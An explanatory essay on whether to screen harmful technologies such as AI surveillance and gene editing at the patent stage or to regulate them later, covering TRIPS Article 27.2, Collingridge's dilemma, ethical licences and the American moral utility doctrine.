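# Screening Harmful Technologies at Creation or Regulating Them Later: Patent Law and AI

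## What a patent grants and where harm can be controlled

Governments can screen harmful technologies at creation, when an institution refuses them legal protection, official recognition or permission before anyone sells or releases them. They can also regulate downstream, through rules, liability and penalties that apply to the sale or use of existing technology. For two centuries, courts and patent offices have at times screened inventions on moral grounds, while product safety law and criminal law mostly apply downstream. AI has reopened the question of when to intervene. Inventors have sought patents on systems that identify members of an ethnic group on camera, and legislators are debating whether to control the most capable models before or after release.

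### The right a patent confers

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange, the inventor must publish how the invention works. A patent application contains a specification, which describes the invention and how to carry it out, and claims, which are numbered statements that define what the patent protects. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets minimum standards for patents. Article 28 lets a patent owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing a patented product. Article 29 requires a description clear enough for a skilled person to follow, and Article 33 sets a term of at least twenty years from filing.

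A patent does not give its owner permission to use the invention. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) tells new owners that they hold only a "right to exclude". Whether they can use their own invention depends on other people's patents and on other laws. An inventor without a patent may still sell the invention because, as a text from Oklahoma State University explains, people are ordinarily free to make and sell what they please without a government grant.

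An invention can therefore be patented without being legal to use or sell. In a 2004 commentary on TRIPS, UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, observes that a new medicine can have a patent for several years before a health regulator lets doctors prescribe it. *Patent Damages and Immoral Inventions* (2022), a post on a patent law blog, mentions thousands of pending American patent applications related to cannabis, which federal law still prohibited. The post also gives the hypothetical example of a patent on a new method of planting car bombs. The patent would give its owner only the right to stop other people from planting bombs that way, which criminal law already forbids them to do.

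An inventor can also protect a technology without a patent by keeping it as a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is confidential. Under Article 39 of TRIPS, an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret can take legal action against people who obtain it dishonestly. Because no office examines trade secrets, none can refuse to protect them.

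Copyright also arises without an examiner's approval, but it covers less. Under Articles 9 and 10 of TRIPS, reproduced in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS AGREEMENT 3*, it protects a computer program as a literary work but not the ideas or methods behind it. A rival may not copy the code but may write new code that does the same job.

Acceptance by a scientific journal or conference brings authors prestige and readers but no power to exclude others from using their work, and rejected authors can still publish elsewhere. For a single AI system, a developer may patent a method, hold copyright in the code, keep the training data secret and publish the results in a paper, so refusing the patent leaves the other three available.

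### One invention from idea to use

Suppose an engineer works out how a street camera can estimate the ethnicity of the people it films. At first only the engineer, their employer and perhaps a funder know of the idea, and any of them can drop it. An outside authority can intervene only if a law already regulates the research itself, for example by requiring a licence or an ethics review.

The engineer then has to choose between keeping the method secret and filing a patent application. Under section 181 of the US Patent Act, the federal government can keep an application secret if the invention bears on national security. Other statutes bar patents on nuclear weapons and human organisms, according to *Patent Damages and Immoral Inventions*.

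An examiner next compares the claims with earlier technology and asks whether the invention is new, inventive and capable of industrial application. In many countries the examiner may also ask whether putting it on the market would offend morality. The American inquiry goes back to a judge's remarks in *Lowell v. Lewis* (1817), the European one rests on Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention, and China introduced rules for AI patents in 2026. The examiner can reject the application, or accept it only with narrower claims, but has no power over how a police force later uses the camera. Examiners also have no special training in ethics or risk assessment, according to UNCTAD, citing the patent scholar Rainer Moufang.

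Most offices publish an application about eighteen months after filing, often before deciding whether to grant the patent. Anyone can then read how the camera works, which matters because makers of surveillance systems otherwise rely heavily on trade secrets. Wernick (2023), in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*, reports that after researchers drew attention to Chinese face-recognition patents that explicitly covered the tracking of Uyghurs, the owners amended one and withdrew two. Only three patents changed, and withdrawing a patent does not stop the technology from being used, but the pressure came from outside the patent office and depended on publication. Wernick also suggests that patent offices alert the authorities that oversee AI to worrying applications, possibly before publication.

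Once a patent is granted, its owner can license the camera freely, refuse to license it, or offer only an ethical licence that forbids harmful uses. Wernick writes that the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the atomic bomb to keep others from using it. But an owner's control has large gaps. An American patent has effect only in the United States and its territories, according to the government guide *What is a Patent*, and the owner's control ends when the patent expires. The US government may also use any patented invention without the owner's consent as long as it pays compensation, so an owner who objects to surveillance cannot keep the camera from a federal agency. Outsiders who think the camera is dangerous have even less control. Anyone can ask the USPTO to reexamine a granted patent, but only on the basis of earlier patents and printed publications.

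Product regulators and export authorities become involved when the camera is sold. The European Union, for example, can control exports of covert digital surveillance tools when there is a risk of human rights violations in the destination country. A police force that installs the camera answers to courts, data-protection authorities and the legislature, and anyone the system wrongly flags may be able to sue. Rules at this stage can also differ by use, for example by allowing police to search for a missing child but not to monitor a minority group.

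### Collingridge's dilemma

The camera is easy to stop while it is only an idea, but hardly anyone can tell at that stage whether it should be stopped. Ten years later the harm may be obvious, but by then cities have bought the system, police have built routines around it and its makers have lobbyists. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the standard version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that a technology can be controlled in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Once those consequences are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

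Collingridge still thought control was possible, and much of the book is about choosing technologies that leave room for mistakes. One measure of this is control cost, the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out wrong. It tends to be high for projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge's cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Collingridge therefore advised keeping several options open, preferring small and reversible steps, and continuing to monitor technologies after they have become entrenched. Genus and Stirling report that some later critics find the split between early and late too simple, because designers, users and regulators can also shape a technology while it develops. The camera partly supports these critics, since publication, licensing and export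 control all come between the early and late stages.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares Collingridge's dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies did much better than a strict reading of the dilemma would predict. One reason is that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A factory may use a new process, but chemists already know what its emissions do, and regulators already know how to limit them. Even so, control usually came late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone reduced their emissions, and such late control succeeds only if the environment can withstand the delay.

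Nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example, is a harder case because its accidents are rare and complicated. The article credits its safety record to backup systems and to the small number of plants, which are run by technically competent organisations. It puts Chernobyl's toll at roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired electricity in 2010 alone. Chernobyl also emptied towns, so deaths are only part of its harm, but the comparison weakens the idea that a society cannot manage a technology once it has committed to it.

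The article also lists cases where control has gone badly: risks that work through a newly discovered mechanism, risks that depend on how people and governments respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI is much more like these cases than like a factory chimney. The camera is too, because although its optics are well understood, its danger depends on who is watching and why.

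A patent examiner has to judge an invention when the least is known about how it will be used. Wernick describes a mismatch within the examination, where the examiner judges novelty and inventive step by what people knew on the filing date but must judge morality by guessing how someone will commercialise the invention. Surveillance platforms make this guess harder because they combine many patents with unpatentable software and ordinary sensors, and the harm may come from the combination. An examiner who reads one application at a time could approve every patented part without seeing the platform as a whole.

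### Article 27.2 of TRIPS

World trade law limits how far a patent office may go in making that guess. Article 27.1 of TRIPS requires members to offer patents in all fields of technology for inventions that are new, inventive and capable of industrial application. Article 27.2 lets members exclude an invention from patentability if preventing its "commercial exploitation" within their territory "is necessary to protect ordre public or morality", which includes protecting "human, animal or plant life or health" and avoiding "serious prejudice to the environment". Members may not exclude an invention "merely because the exploitation is prohibited by their law".

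*Ordre public* is a French legal term with no exact English equivalent. In European patent law it means public security, the physical safety of individuals and the basic order of society, though UNCTAD sees no reason why other countries must adopt this meaning. The word "may" leaves a country free to have no moral exclusion at all.

A country can use Article 27.2 to deny a patent only if it is necessary to prevent the invention's commercial exploitation. A health ministry that wants a medicine sold cheaply and widely cannot use the article to deny it a patent, because the ministry wants the medicine on sale. The exception also does not cover concerns about non-commercial research or, on UNCTAD's reading, harm in another country. That last limit makes the exception harder to apply to surveillance technology, which a firm may build in one country for use in another.

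*Human Embryos, Patents and Global Trade* (Porter, 2010) sets out competing positions on whether a country must ban the sale of an invention before refusing to patent it. Dan Leskien and Michael Flitner hold that a country need only show that exploitation ought to be stopped, because the drafters required that a ban be necessary and could easily have required one already in force. Others would borrow the European Patent Office's case law on morality, or the test that trade tribunals apply to import restrictions. Under that test, a measure is necessary only if no reasonable alternative would interfere less with trade. A 1990 panel rejected Thailand's restrictions on cigarette imports because the government could have used measures such as anti-smoking campaigns, while in 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted a French ban on asbestos.

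Porter argues that a government must ban the sale of a product before refusing it a patent, since it can hardly call keeping the product off the market necessary while letting shops sell it. Porter also fears that a country could reject foreign drug patents on a moral pretext and then let its own manufacturers copy the drugs. Porter thinks the trade tribunals' test adds nothing, because refusing a patent does not stop sales, so a refusal without a ban could never pass it. Leskien and Flitner's reading fits the literal wording better, but Porter's better explains why a trade agreement would contain such a clause. No WTO panel had ruled on the matter when Porter wrote.

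Where a ban does exist, the proviso prevents a patent office from relying on it alone to refuse a patent. Article 4*quater* of an older treaty, the Paris Convention, similarly prevents a country from refusing a patent on the ground that domestic law restricts the product's sale. Porter explains that some sales bans may rest on technical rather than moral concerns, and reads the proviso as covering only that narrow group of inventions. A manufacturer may also want to make the product for export. An earlier draft would have let countries refuse patents to secure compliance with their own laws, but the negotiators left this out of the final text. On Porter's reading, then, a country needs a ban to refuse a patent but cannot rely on the ban alone, whereas Leskien and Flitner think it does not need a ban.

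A new kind of letter bomb, UNCTAD's classic example, would satisfy either reading. Refusing the patent keeps the mechanism out of a published specification, which UNCTAD calls a necessary first step, but it does not stop anyone who already knows the design from building the bomb.

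## What refusing a patent changes

An inventor who is refused a patent on a harmful invention can still build and sell it, unless another law forbids that. But the refusal lowers what the inventor can expect to earn, gives the inventor a reason to keep the method secret, means nobody can stop others from copying the invention, and withholds what some people see as official approval. Each of these effects can reduce or increase harm, depending largely on whether someone would develop the technology without a patent.

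### Investment and copying

Developers pay for research before they know what it will earn. A patent raises the likely return by keeping competitors from copying the invention. *Immoral Patents* (Taylor, 2021) therefore counts patents, public funding and regulation among the ways a government influences contested technologies such as abortion and biotechnology.

Suppose a surveillance tool for police forces would cost a company $10 million to develop. With a patent, the company would charge a high price, sell to 100 forces and earn $18 million, a profit of $8 million. Without one, copiers would quickly undercut it and it would earn only $8 million, a loss of $2 million. If the company expects a refusal, it drops the project, and none of the 100 forces gets the tool.

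Now suppose police forces rarely switch suppliers, so a head start alone earns the company $12 million. It makes a $2 million profit without a patent, so it develops the tool anyway. Copiers enter, the price falls, and 250 forces use the tool. If each force does the same amount of harm with it, refusing the patent has made the total harm two and a half times as large.

An examiner will seldom know which case applies. If *p* is the probability that the company and everyone else would give up on the tool without a patent, the expected number of forces using it after a refusal is 250 × (1 − *p*). Refusal reduces expected use only if this number is below 100, which requires *p* to be above 0.6. Even if the company gave up, a more efficient rival that could develop the tool for $7 million would still make money on $8 million of sales. The calculation also leaves out any good the tool does, since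 a force that searches for missing people counts the same as one that tracks protesters.

Timing weakens the deterrent further. Inventors normally apply once they have worked out the invention, and the refusal may come years later. If the company has already spent $6 million and needs another $4 million to finish the tool, it will finish, because the tool brings in $8 million even without a patent. Refusals discourage development only when developers can anticipate them, which requires a fairly predictable rule. Measuring how much investment a real refusal deters is much harder than calculating it in an invented example.

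Granting the patent limits use only until it expires, when copiers can enter the market. If the tool is still useful after twenty years, the patent will only have delayed the extra 150 users.

The US government recently relied on a patent owner to limit copying of a dangerous product. A forced-reset trigger makes a semi-automatic gun fire much faster. After a federal court in Texas ruled that these triggers were not machine guns, the government settled its litigation with their maker, Rare Breed Triggers. According to the Department of Justice (2025), the company agreed not to design triggers for pistols and to "enforce its patents to prevent infringement that could threaten public safety". Bloomberg Law's *Trigger Device Maker Sues Rival Over Patents Following DOJ Deal* (2026) reports that the company has since sued several competitors.

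Fewer sellers may mean fewer triggers, but the company enforcing the patents also wants to sell as many as it can. *Rare Breed AK-47 and MP5 Forced Reset Triggers in Production*, from Smoking Gun, a site critical of the gun industry, reports that the settlement defines a handgun so narrowly that the company can still make triggers for several kinds of assault pistol. In Minnesota, a lawsuit by a group of states did more than the patents to limit the triggers. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison blocks returns and sales of machine gun conversion devices* (2025) records that the federal firearms agency confirmed it would not return triggers to those states and Rare Breed confirmed it would not sell them there.

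### Secrecy

An inventor who expects a refusal has less reason to apply and may keep the method as a trade secret. Secrecy helps with inventions that become more dangerous as more people learn to make them, such as a new letter bomb. Wernick would leave most surveillance inventions patentable, partly because secrecy does harm when the danger comes from a powerful organisation using a technology that outsiders cannot inspect.

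How much the public loses also depends on the product. Anyone can buy a gun trigger and take it apart, so its maker cannot hide the design for long. But a company can train an AI model by a method that customers never see, and outsiders may never learn of it unless the company patents or publishes it.

A refusal often comes too late to keep the application secret, because the patent office has already published it. The refusal mainly affects later inventors, who learn not to file. If the specification itself is dangerous, a secrecy order like those under section 181 is a better remedy.

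### Official approval

Some people read a patent as a government endorsement. In *The Expressive Impact of Patents*, Holbrook (2006) argues that a patent gives a controversial technology the government's "imprimatur". Holbrook focuses mainly on genetic discoveries about sexual orientation, where a patent could suggest that the government regards gay people as ill. Deaf people and people with dwarfism could take a similar message from patents on other genetic discoveries. Rules on the sale and use of an invention cannot remove this insult, because it does not depend on anyone using the invention.

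The usual reply is that a patent implies no approval, because it only lets its owner exclude others. *Patent Damages and Immoral Inventions* agrees, but concedes that patents on methods of poisoning people might still make it harder for the law to express disapproval. The post also cites two Supreme Court decisions that stop the USPTO from refusing to register vulgar or disparaging trademarks, even if some people see registration as approval. But those decisions rest on freedom of speech, and a method of poisoning people is not speech in the way a brand name is.

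People sometimes mistake a patent for official approval. When Congress considered a bill on patented tax strategies, a sponsor complained that such patents misled taxpayers into thinking the strategies were valid under tax law. Where buyers or investors make this mistake, refusing a patent removes a selling point. Refusal makes little difference to a criminal gang or a secret police force, which does not need a selling point.

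Moral screening can also make the misunderstanding worse. An office that never judges morality can truthfully say that its patents imply no approval. Once an office refuses some inventions as immoral, people have more reason to think it approves of the rest, including harmful ones its examiners missed.

### Errors in screening

Examiners will make mistakes, and the share of refusals that are wrong depends heavily on how rare harmful inventions are. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, of which 1%, or 100, are for harmful inventions. If examiners catch 80% of these, they refuse 80 and miss 20. If they also wrongly refuse 5% of the 9,900 harmless inventions, that adds 495 refusals. Only 80 of the 575 refusals, or about 14%, are then correct.

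These examiners judge harmless inventions correctly 95% of the time. Most of their refusals are still wrong because there are 99 harmless applications for every harmful one. If the examiners stay equally accurate, the results change with the share of applications that are harmful:

| Share of applications that are harmful | Harmful inventions refused | Harmless inventions refused | Share of refusals that are right |
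|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

Half the refusals are right when just under 6% of applications are harmful. A patent office could get closer to that accuracy by screening only fields where harmful inventions are common, but it would then miss harmful inventions in other fields.

Catching more harmful inventions does little to make refusals more accurate. If 100 of 10,000 inventions were harmful, examiners who caught all 100 would still be right in only 17% of their refusals. Under a narrower rule that caught just 40 but wrongly refused only 0.5% of the harmless inventions, about 45% of refusals would be correct. The other 60 harmful inventions would get patents.

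Even a correct refusal may fail to prevent harm. Suppose the 80 harmful inventions that examiners refuse are all like the surveillance tool, and that refusal stops half of them. Stopping 40 tools with 100 users each removes 4,000 users. Developers build the other 40 anyway, and each gains 150 users because copiers enter the market, which adds 6,000. Total use rises by 2,000 even though all 80 refusals were correct. By the same reasoning, the 495 wrong refusals do less damage than they seem to, since harmless inventions that survive without a patent may become cheaper and more widely used.

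### Szilard's secret patent

A government can also grant the patent and rely on the owner to limit harm. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, tried a version of this. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, and applied for a British patent in June 1934. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he wanted to prevent harmful use of the idea and offered the patent to the British government for free, so that secrecy law would cover it. The War Office declined in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted in February 1936.

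The specification in Szilard's patent describes neither a bomb nor a workable reactor, although the Nuclear Weapon Archive treats it as a patent on the atomic bomb. Szilard did not yet know that uranium could split. He relied mostly on reactions involving lighter elements such as beryllium, and those reactions would probably not have sustained themselves.

Any force the arrangement had came from secrecy, because the right to exclude was almost useless against a weapon. A British patent had no effect in Germany, where chemists discovered fission in 1938 without Szilard's specification. Much of the important early work was laboratory research, which many patent systems now exempt from infringement. A patent owner could not have detected a secret weapons programme, and a lawsuit would hardly have made a government at war stop its programme. Szilard had also given the patent to a navy, which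 had an obvious interest in powerful weapons. By the time the British office published the patent in September 1949, both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested atomic bombs.

### Ethical licences for gene editing

Ethical licences are a more practical way for a patent owner to restrain others, and the best examples come from gene editing. CRISPR is a relatively cheap and accurate method of changing DNA, and the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns some of the basic patents on it. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes two of the institute's licences.

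In 2014 the institute gave Editas Medicine exclusive rights to use its CRISPR patents for human medicine. Editas agreed not to modify human embryos, eggs or sperm, and not to modify animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people. In 2016 the institute let the seed company Monsanto use CRISPR in agriculture, but not to make gene drives, which spread an altered gene rapidly through a population, or sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy again every year. Monsanto also may not use it for research aimed at selling tobacco products.

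A licence can permit acceptable uses of a technology and forbid harmful ones, which a patent office cannot do by refusing the patent. The Broad Institute's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* acknowledges that tobacco plants are useful in basic research and for making therapeutic proteins, and the Monsanto licence forbids work on tobacco only when it is aimed at commercial tobacco products. Guerrini and colleagues add that a patent owner can decide alone to impose licence terms, whereas many people must agree to pass a law, and that courts can enforce a licence, unlike most professional guidelines.

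An earlier licence does seem to have prevented a use that the inventor opposed. Alan Roses, a neurologist who identified genetic risk factors for Alzheimer's disease, allowed testing only for people with a doctor's certification. Ebrahim (2025) recounts in *Bioethics of Patents and Licensing* that the company Smart Genetics wanted to sell tests directly to consumers. Roses and Duke University objected that this would break the licence, and the company eventually closed.

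These restrictions cost the owner money, because licensees pay less for narrower rights. Guerrini and colleagues accept that some owners will refuse to bear this cost, and that one might even license uses that most people consider unethical. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to cancer to stop competitors from offering cheaper and wider testing, until the Supreme Court ruled against patents on human genes in 2013. *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021) argues that the Myriad case is enough to show that society cannot depend on owners' goodwill.

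The number of patent owners also matters. The University of California has its own basic CRISPR patents. If a scientist needs permission from both the university and the Broad Institute, either can forbid a harmful use. But if the scientist can switch to another technique, a restriction works only when every owner imposes it. Two older gene-editing techniques, zinc-finger nucleases and TALENs, remain in use, so someone whom the Broad Institute turns away may be able to use one of them instead.

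Guerrini and colleagues see the expiry of patents as an advantage, because it gives society time to decide on permanent rules without letting a private owner decide forever. That works only if legislators use the time. Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021) warn in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents* that private restrictions could reverse quickly, so a restriction may not last the patent's full term. They also note that the US government has a free licence to inventions made with certain kinds of federal funding. It can use any other patented invention if it pays.

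National borders are a bigger problem, because a licence binds only those who sign it, and the owner can sue anyone else only in a country where it holds a patent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR, four years after Editas had agreed not to edit embryos at all. No patent owner had prevented the experiment, and an owner cannot sue over an experiment it doesn't know about. The Chinese authorities later punished He.

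Ethical licences are weaker where a research exemption lets scientists test a patented invention without permission. Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned to enforce gene-drive patents against academics who did not disclose their research plans and the safety issues involved. A broad exemption would defeat much of that plan. American courts interpret their exemption very narrowly, so the plan has a better chance in the United States than in many other countries.

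Even if a licence works, the patent owner has made a decision for the whole of society without answering to voters. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of technology policy, has proposed putting the government in charge, with a committee of health, environmental, business and patent specialists. The committee would help decide which gene-editing inventions should receive ordinary patents, which should be subject to compulsory licensing, and which the patent office should exclude. She models the proposal on how Congress used patent law to control atomic technology in the 1940s.

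*Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* objects that the moral disagreements would move into the committee, and that a company could avoid the conditions by not patenting in that country. It argues instead for an ethics committee at the World Trade Organization. A country that adopted one of this committee's recommendations could refuse to enforce a patent unless the owner followed the recommendation worldwide. Owners might also have to let others sue rogue clinics in places where the owner had a patent but did not want to sue. This would work across borders better than an ordinary ethical licence, but it would give governments no leverage over a developer who relies on secrecy instead of patents.

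### Patents and licences against dangerous AI

The forum post *Patent Trolling to Save the World* proposes a much more aggressive use of patents, in which researchers who foresee a dangerous AI method invent it first, patent it and refuse to let anyone use it. Its example is FlashAttention, a technique that speeds up transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. The post argues that if an activist had patented FlashAttention and blocked its use, AI would have been slower and less profitable, and fewer people would have worked on it.

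The post's author, who admits to knowing little about patent law, sees several problems. If the inventor is more than twenty years ahead of everyone else, the patent expires before it can block anyone, and publishing the method has only helped rivals. This is unlikely to matter much in a field that changes as quickly as AI. A research exemption could protect academics, although they might lose interest in a method industry could not use. An American patent would not stop a laboratory in China from training a model there, but it would apply to many of the leading developers.

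Detection is a much more serious obstacle. A company can use a patented training method in private, and others may be unable to tell from the finished model. Even if the owner finds out, rivals may be able to change the method just enough to avoid the patent. An owner who wins in court may still be unable to stop the use, because since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a successful patent owner has had no automatic right to an order against further infringement. The court may instead award a royalty, which a rich company can pay while it continues to use the method.

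One commenter objected that large technology companies often protect themselves from patent suits by building up their own patents and exchanging licences with other companies. If AI laboratories did the same, they would have to publish methods that they now keep secret. The author was persuaded that this made the plan unproductive for reducing extinction risk from AI. Another commenter suggested patenting many speculative ideas without doing the research, but a valid patent needs a workable description, which rules out the vaguest ideas.

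The plan also needs an owner who is willing to give up the profits, and large AI companies have been moving towards sharing their patents with one another. In April 2026 Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched the Shared AI License Foundation, or SAIL. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes a worldwide, royalty-free licence among nine companies, covering patents on foundation models (models trained on broad data for many uses). Under those terms, a member would struggle to use a covered patent to stop another member from training a dangerous model.

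OpenAI has separately pledged to use its patents only defensively, according to Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law on OpenAI Patent Pledge*. SAIL does not cover outsiders' patents, so an activist could still sue its members. But ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* reports that SAIL hopes to keep money out of legal disputes, including those with patent owners that, like such an activist, make no products.

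Other proposals attach ethical conditions to AI models and data that developers want to share. Cason Schmit and Jennifer Wagner's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (Undark, 2023) proposes using copyleft licences, which let people reuse a work if they apply the same terms to what they make from it. Users might have to assess risks, label deepfakes or report bias. Developers would pool their enforcement rights in a body that could fine offenders. Schmit and Wagner call this body a "troll for good". *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence that would extend obligations from open-source training code to the models trained on it.

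Copyright lasts longer than a patent and applies in most countries without an application, so expiry and borders are smaller problems here. But exceptions for research or fair use may allow training without a licence, and outsiders may be unable to tell what data a developer used. A developer that builds its own model from its own data never has to accept the conditions. Schmit and Wagner answer that staying outside would become expensive as more developers shared their work under the licence. This is plausible for small companies that depend on shared models, but less so for the largest laboratories, which can afford to build their own.

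### Denying damages for harmful inventions

A court could leave a patent in force but refuse to compensate its owner when someone copies the invention. *Patent Damages and Immoral Inventions* gives the example of a drug lord who patents an efficient way to manage a cartel and then sues a rival cartel for using it. The post's author thinks a court would probably refuse damages because the money would support a criminal business. Cannabis is a more realistic example, because some American states allow its sale despite the federal ban. As of 2022, the author knew of no ruling on whether a patent owner could recover lost profits from such a business.

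Courts have an advantage over patent examiners because they decide after people have started using the invention. A court could award damages when a rival copies a camera system to find missing children, but refuse them when a rival copies it to track a minority.

The effect depends on which remedies the court withholds. If it denies damages but still orders copiers to stop, the owner can keep the market and profit from its own sales. If it withholds both remedies, copiers can enter freely, much as they could after a refusal. In the earlier example, 250 police forces would then use the surveillance tool, and the patent's published specification would help the copiers.

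American law already limits remedies for patents on surgical methods. Anderson (2020) explains that owners cannot enforce these patents against doctors or health care facilities, the only realistic direct infringers. Inventors still regularly apply for them, at an average cost of more than $20,000. So limiting remedies may not discourage patenting, perhaps because a patent has other uses, such as impressing customers or investors.

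Denying damages also has little effect on the other weaknesses of patents. The rule lasts only as long as the patent and applies only in the country whose courts adopt it. Exempt research produces no damages to deny, and owners cannot sue over infringement they cannot detect. The rule does target owners who want to profit from a harmful use, but only if they sue, so a company that sells a harmful product and has no copiers can keep all its profits.

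## Moral utility in American patent law

American courts once went further than withholding damages and declared patents on harmful inventions void. They relied on moral utility, the doctrine that an invention harmful to morals or society is not "useful" and so cannot be patented. Judges applied it mainly to gambling machines and to products designed to deceive buyers, and had largely abandoned it by the end of the twentieth century.

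### Justice Story and the water pump

The doctrine began with *Lowell v. Lewis*, an 1817 case in a federal court in Massachusetts that raised no moral issue. Francis Lowell owned a patent on a pump whose valves left more room for water to pass, and he sued Winslow Lewis over a rival pump. Lewis's lawyers argued that the patent was void unless Lowell's pump was better than ordinary pumps. Justice Joseph Story rejected this argument in his instructions to the jury.

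The Patent Act of 1793 covered any "new and useful" invention. Story told the jury that an invention was useful unless it was "frivolous or injurious to the well-being, good policy, or sound morals of society". His examples of inventions that failed this test were new ways to poison people, to promote debauchery and to make private assassination easier. Any other invention could deserve a patent even if it was barely useful. How useful it was mattered to the owner but not to the public, because a poor invention would "silently sink into contempt and disregard".

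Story's main purpose was to set a low bar for ordinary usefulness. Nobody had suggested that the pump was harmful. As Ho (2000) points out in *Splicing Morality and Patent Law*, the remarks about poison and assassination were therefore dicta, which are comments a judge makes in passing that do not bind later courts.

Story also did not explain how to treat an invention with both good and bad uses. In *Bedford v. Hunt*, another early case, he called an invention useful if it "may be applied to some beneficial use in society" (quoted in Spiel, 2017, *Deceptive Patents*), which suggests that one good use is enough. But he also wanted an invention to have "no obnoxious or mischievous tendency", and many useful inventions have one. Later judges could therefore cite Story for either a strict test or a lenient one.

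### Gambling machines

A federal court in Illinois took the strict approach in *National Automatic Device Co. v. Lloyd* (1889). The invention was a "Toy Automatic Race-Course", in which a nickel released a clockwork motor that spun model horses around a shaft. Drinkers in saloons bet on which horse would stop first. When the patent owner asked for an order against a rival, Judge Blodgett refused because people had used the machine only for gambling. The owner argued that it could also be a child's toy. Blodgett answered that nobody had yet used it as one, though he conceded that a useful application might still turn up. The patent office had granted the patent thirteen days earlier.

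In *Schultze v. Holtz* (1897), a federal court in California rejected two patents on a coin-operated machine without hearing any witnesses for the defence. The defendants swore in their written answer that saloons used the machine only for gambling and that it had no other possible use. The patent owner called witnesses to show that the defendants had copied the machine, but offered no evidence of an innocent use. That year, the same court also refused to protect the design of a card-playing slot machine in *Reliance Novelty Co. v. Dworzek*.

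Some patent owners tried harder to find a respectable use. *Brewer v. Lichtenstein* (1922) concerned a punch board, which had a paper slip hidden in each of its many sealed holes. A customer might pay five cents to push out a slip, which was good for five cents' worth of cigars or chewing gum and occasionally a prize as well. The owner suggested that a shopkeeper could count the punched holes to work out the day's takings. The court replied that chalk marks on the wall would work just as well, and that hiding the slips, an essential part of the patent claims, didn't help with the accounts. It also found that an identical device had been patented in 1893, so the patent would have failed even without the moral objection.

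As late as 1936, in *Meyer v. Buckley Mfg. Co.*, a federal judge in Illinois ruled against a patent on a machine in which players dug for prizes with a small mechanical shovel. The judge called the machine "at most a device for playing a game of chance" because it could not reliably deliver the item a customer wanted.

The most important contrary ruling came from the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, in *Fuller v. Berger* (1903). The invention kept recently inserted coins visible so that anyone using fake ones might be caught. A maker of coin-operated banjos had wanted such a device but would not pay the inventor's price. The Mills Novelty Company acquired it and used it only to protect gambling machines. A rival maker of gambling machines copied it and argued that the patent was void because the device was used for gambling.

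The court tested the argument on Colt's revolver, which people use for self-defence but also for murder. If any harmful use made an invention unpatentable, the steam engine and the electric railway would have been unpatentable too. If judges had to weigh the good uses against the bad, a patent's validity would depend on a question they often could not answer reliably. The court therefore held that a patent was valid if the invention was capable of at least one good use, even if nobody had yet used it that way or people used it more often for bad purposes. Since the detector would work just as well on a banjo, the patent was valid.

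The toy race-course would probably have passed this test, because a child could have played with it. The punch board still failed in 1922, in an opinion by the same judge, because its hidden slips were useful only in a lottery.

The majority in *Fuller* also doubted that refusing to enforce the patent would reduce gambling. A refusal would let the rival and everyone else use the detector, whereas an order against the rival would at least keep the detector out of other companies' gambling machines. In dissent, Judge Grosscup thought the order's only practical effect would be to help Mills make and sell gambling machines, when every state and territory except perhaps New Mexico condemned gambling. He was not sure that a patent owner may even leave an invention unused, which only withholds a benefit from society, and he thought a court should not help an owner who uses an invention to do harm.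 Both predictions about the order's effect were plausible, since it would help one gambling business by restraining another.

### Spotted tobacco and imitation stockings

Courts also applied the doctrine to deception. Spiel traces this to *Klein v. Russell* (1873), a dispute over a process for treating sheepskin gloves so that sellers could pass them off as dogskin. The Supreme Court approved a jury instruction that the patent owner could not win if the process was useful only for fraud.

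*Rickard v. Du Bon* (1900) shows how such patents got past the patent office. A lot of good tobacco happened to grow in places where insects or dew spotted the leaves, and many smokers wrongly came to believe that spotted wrappers made better cigars. The inventors sprayed growing plants with chemicals such as potash to produce similar spots. In their first application, they stated that nobody could tell the leaves from expensive Sumatra tobacco, and the office rejected it as a fraud on the public. They deleted those passages and wrote that potash made the leaves burn better. The office's board of examiners rejected the application again, but the commissioner of patents granted it after two cigar manufacturers swore that the treatment improved the tobacco.

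The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, compared the two versions, considered the trial evidence and concluded that the spray did not improve the tobacco's quality. It held that Congress had not meant to protect inventions that offered the public only "the opportunity of profiting by deception and fraud". An applicant who knows the moral test can describe an invention to suit it. The court had an advantage over the commissioner because both sides had called witnesses and the tobacco was already on sale.

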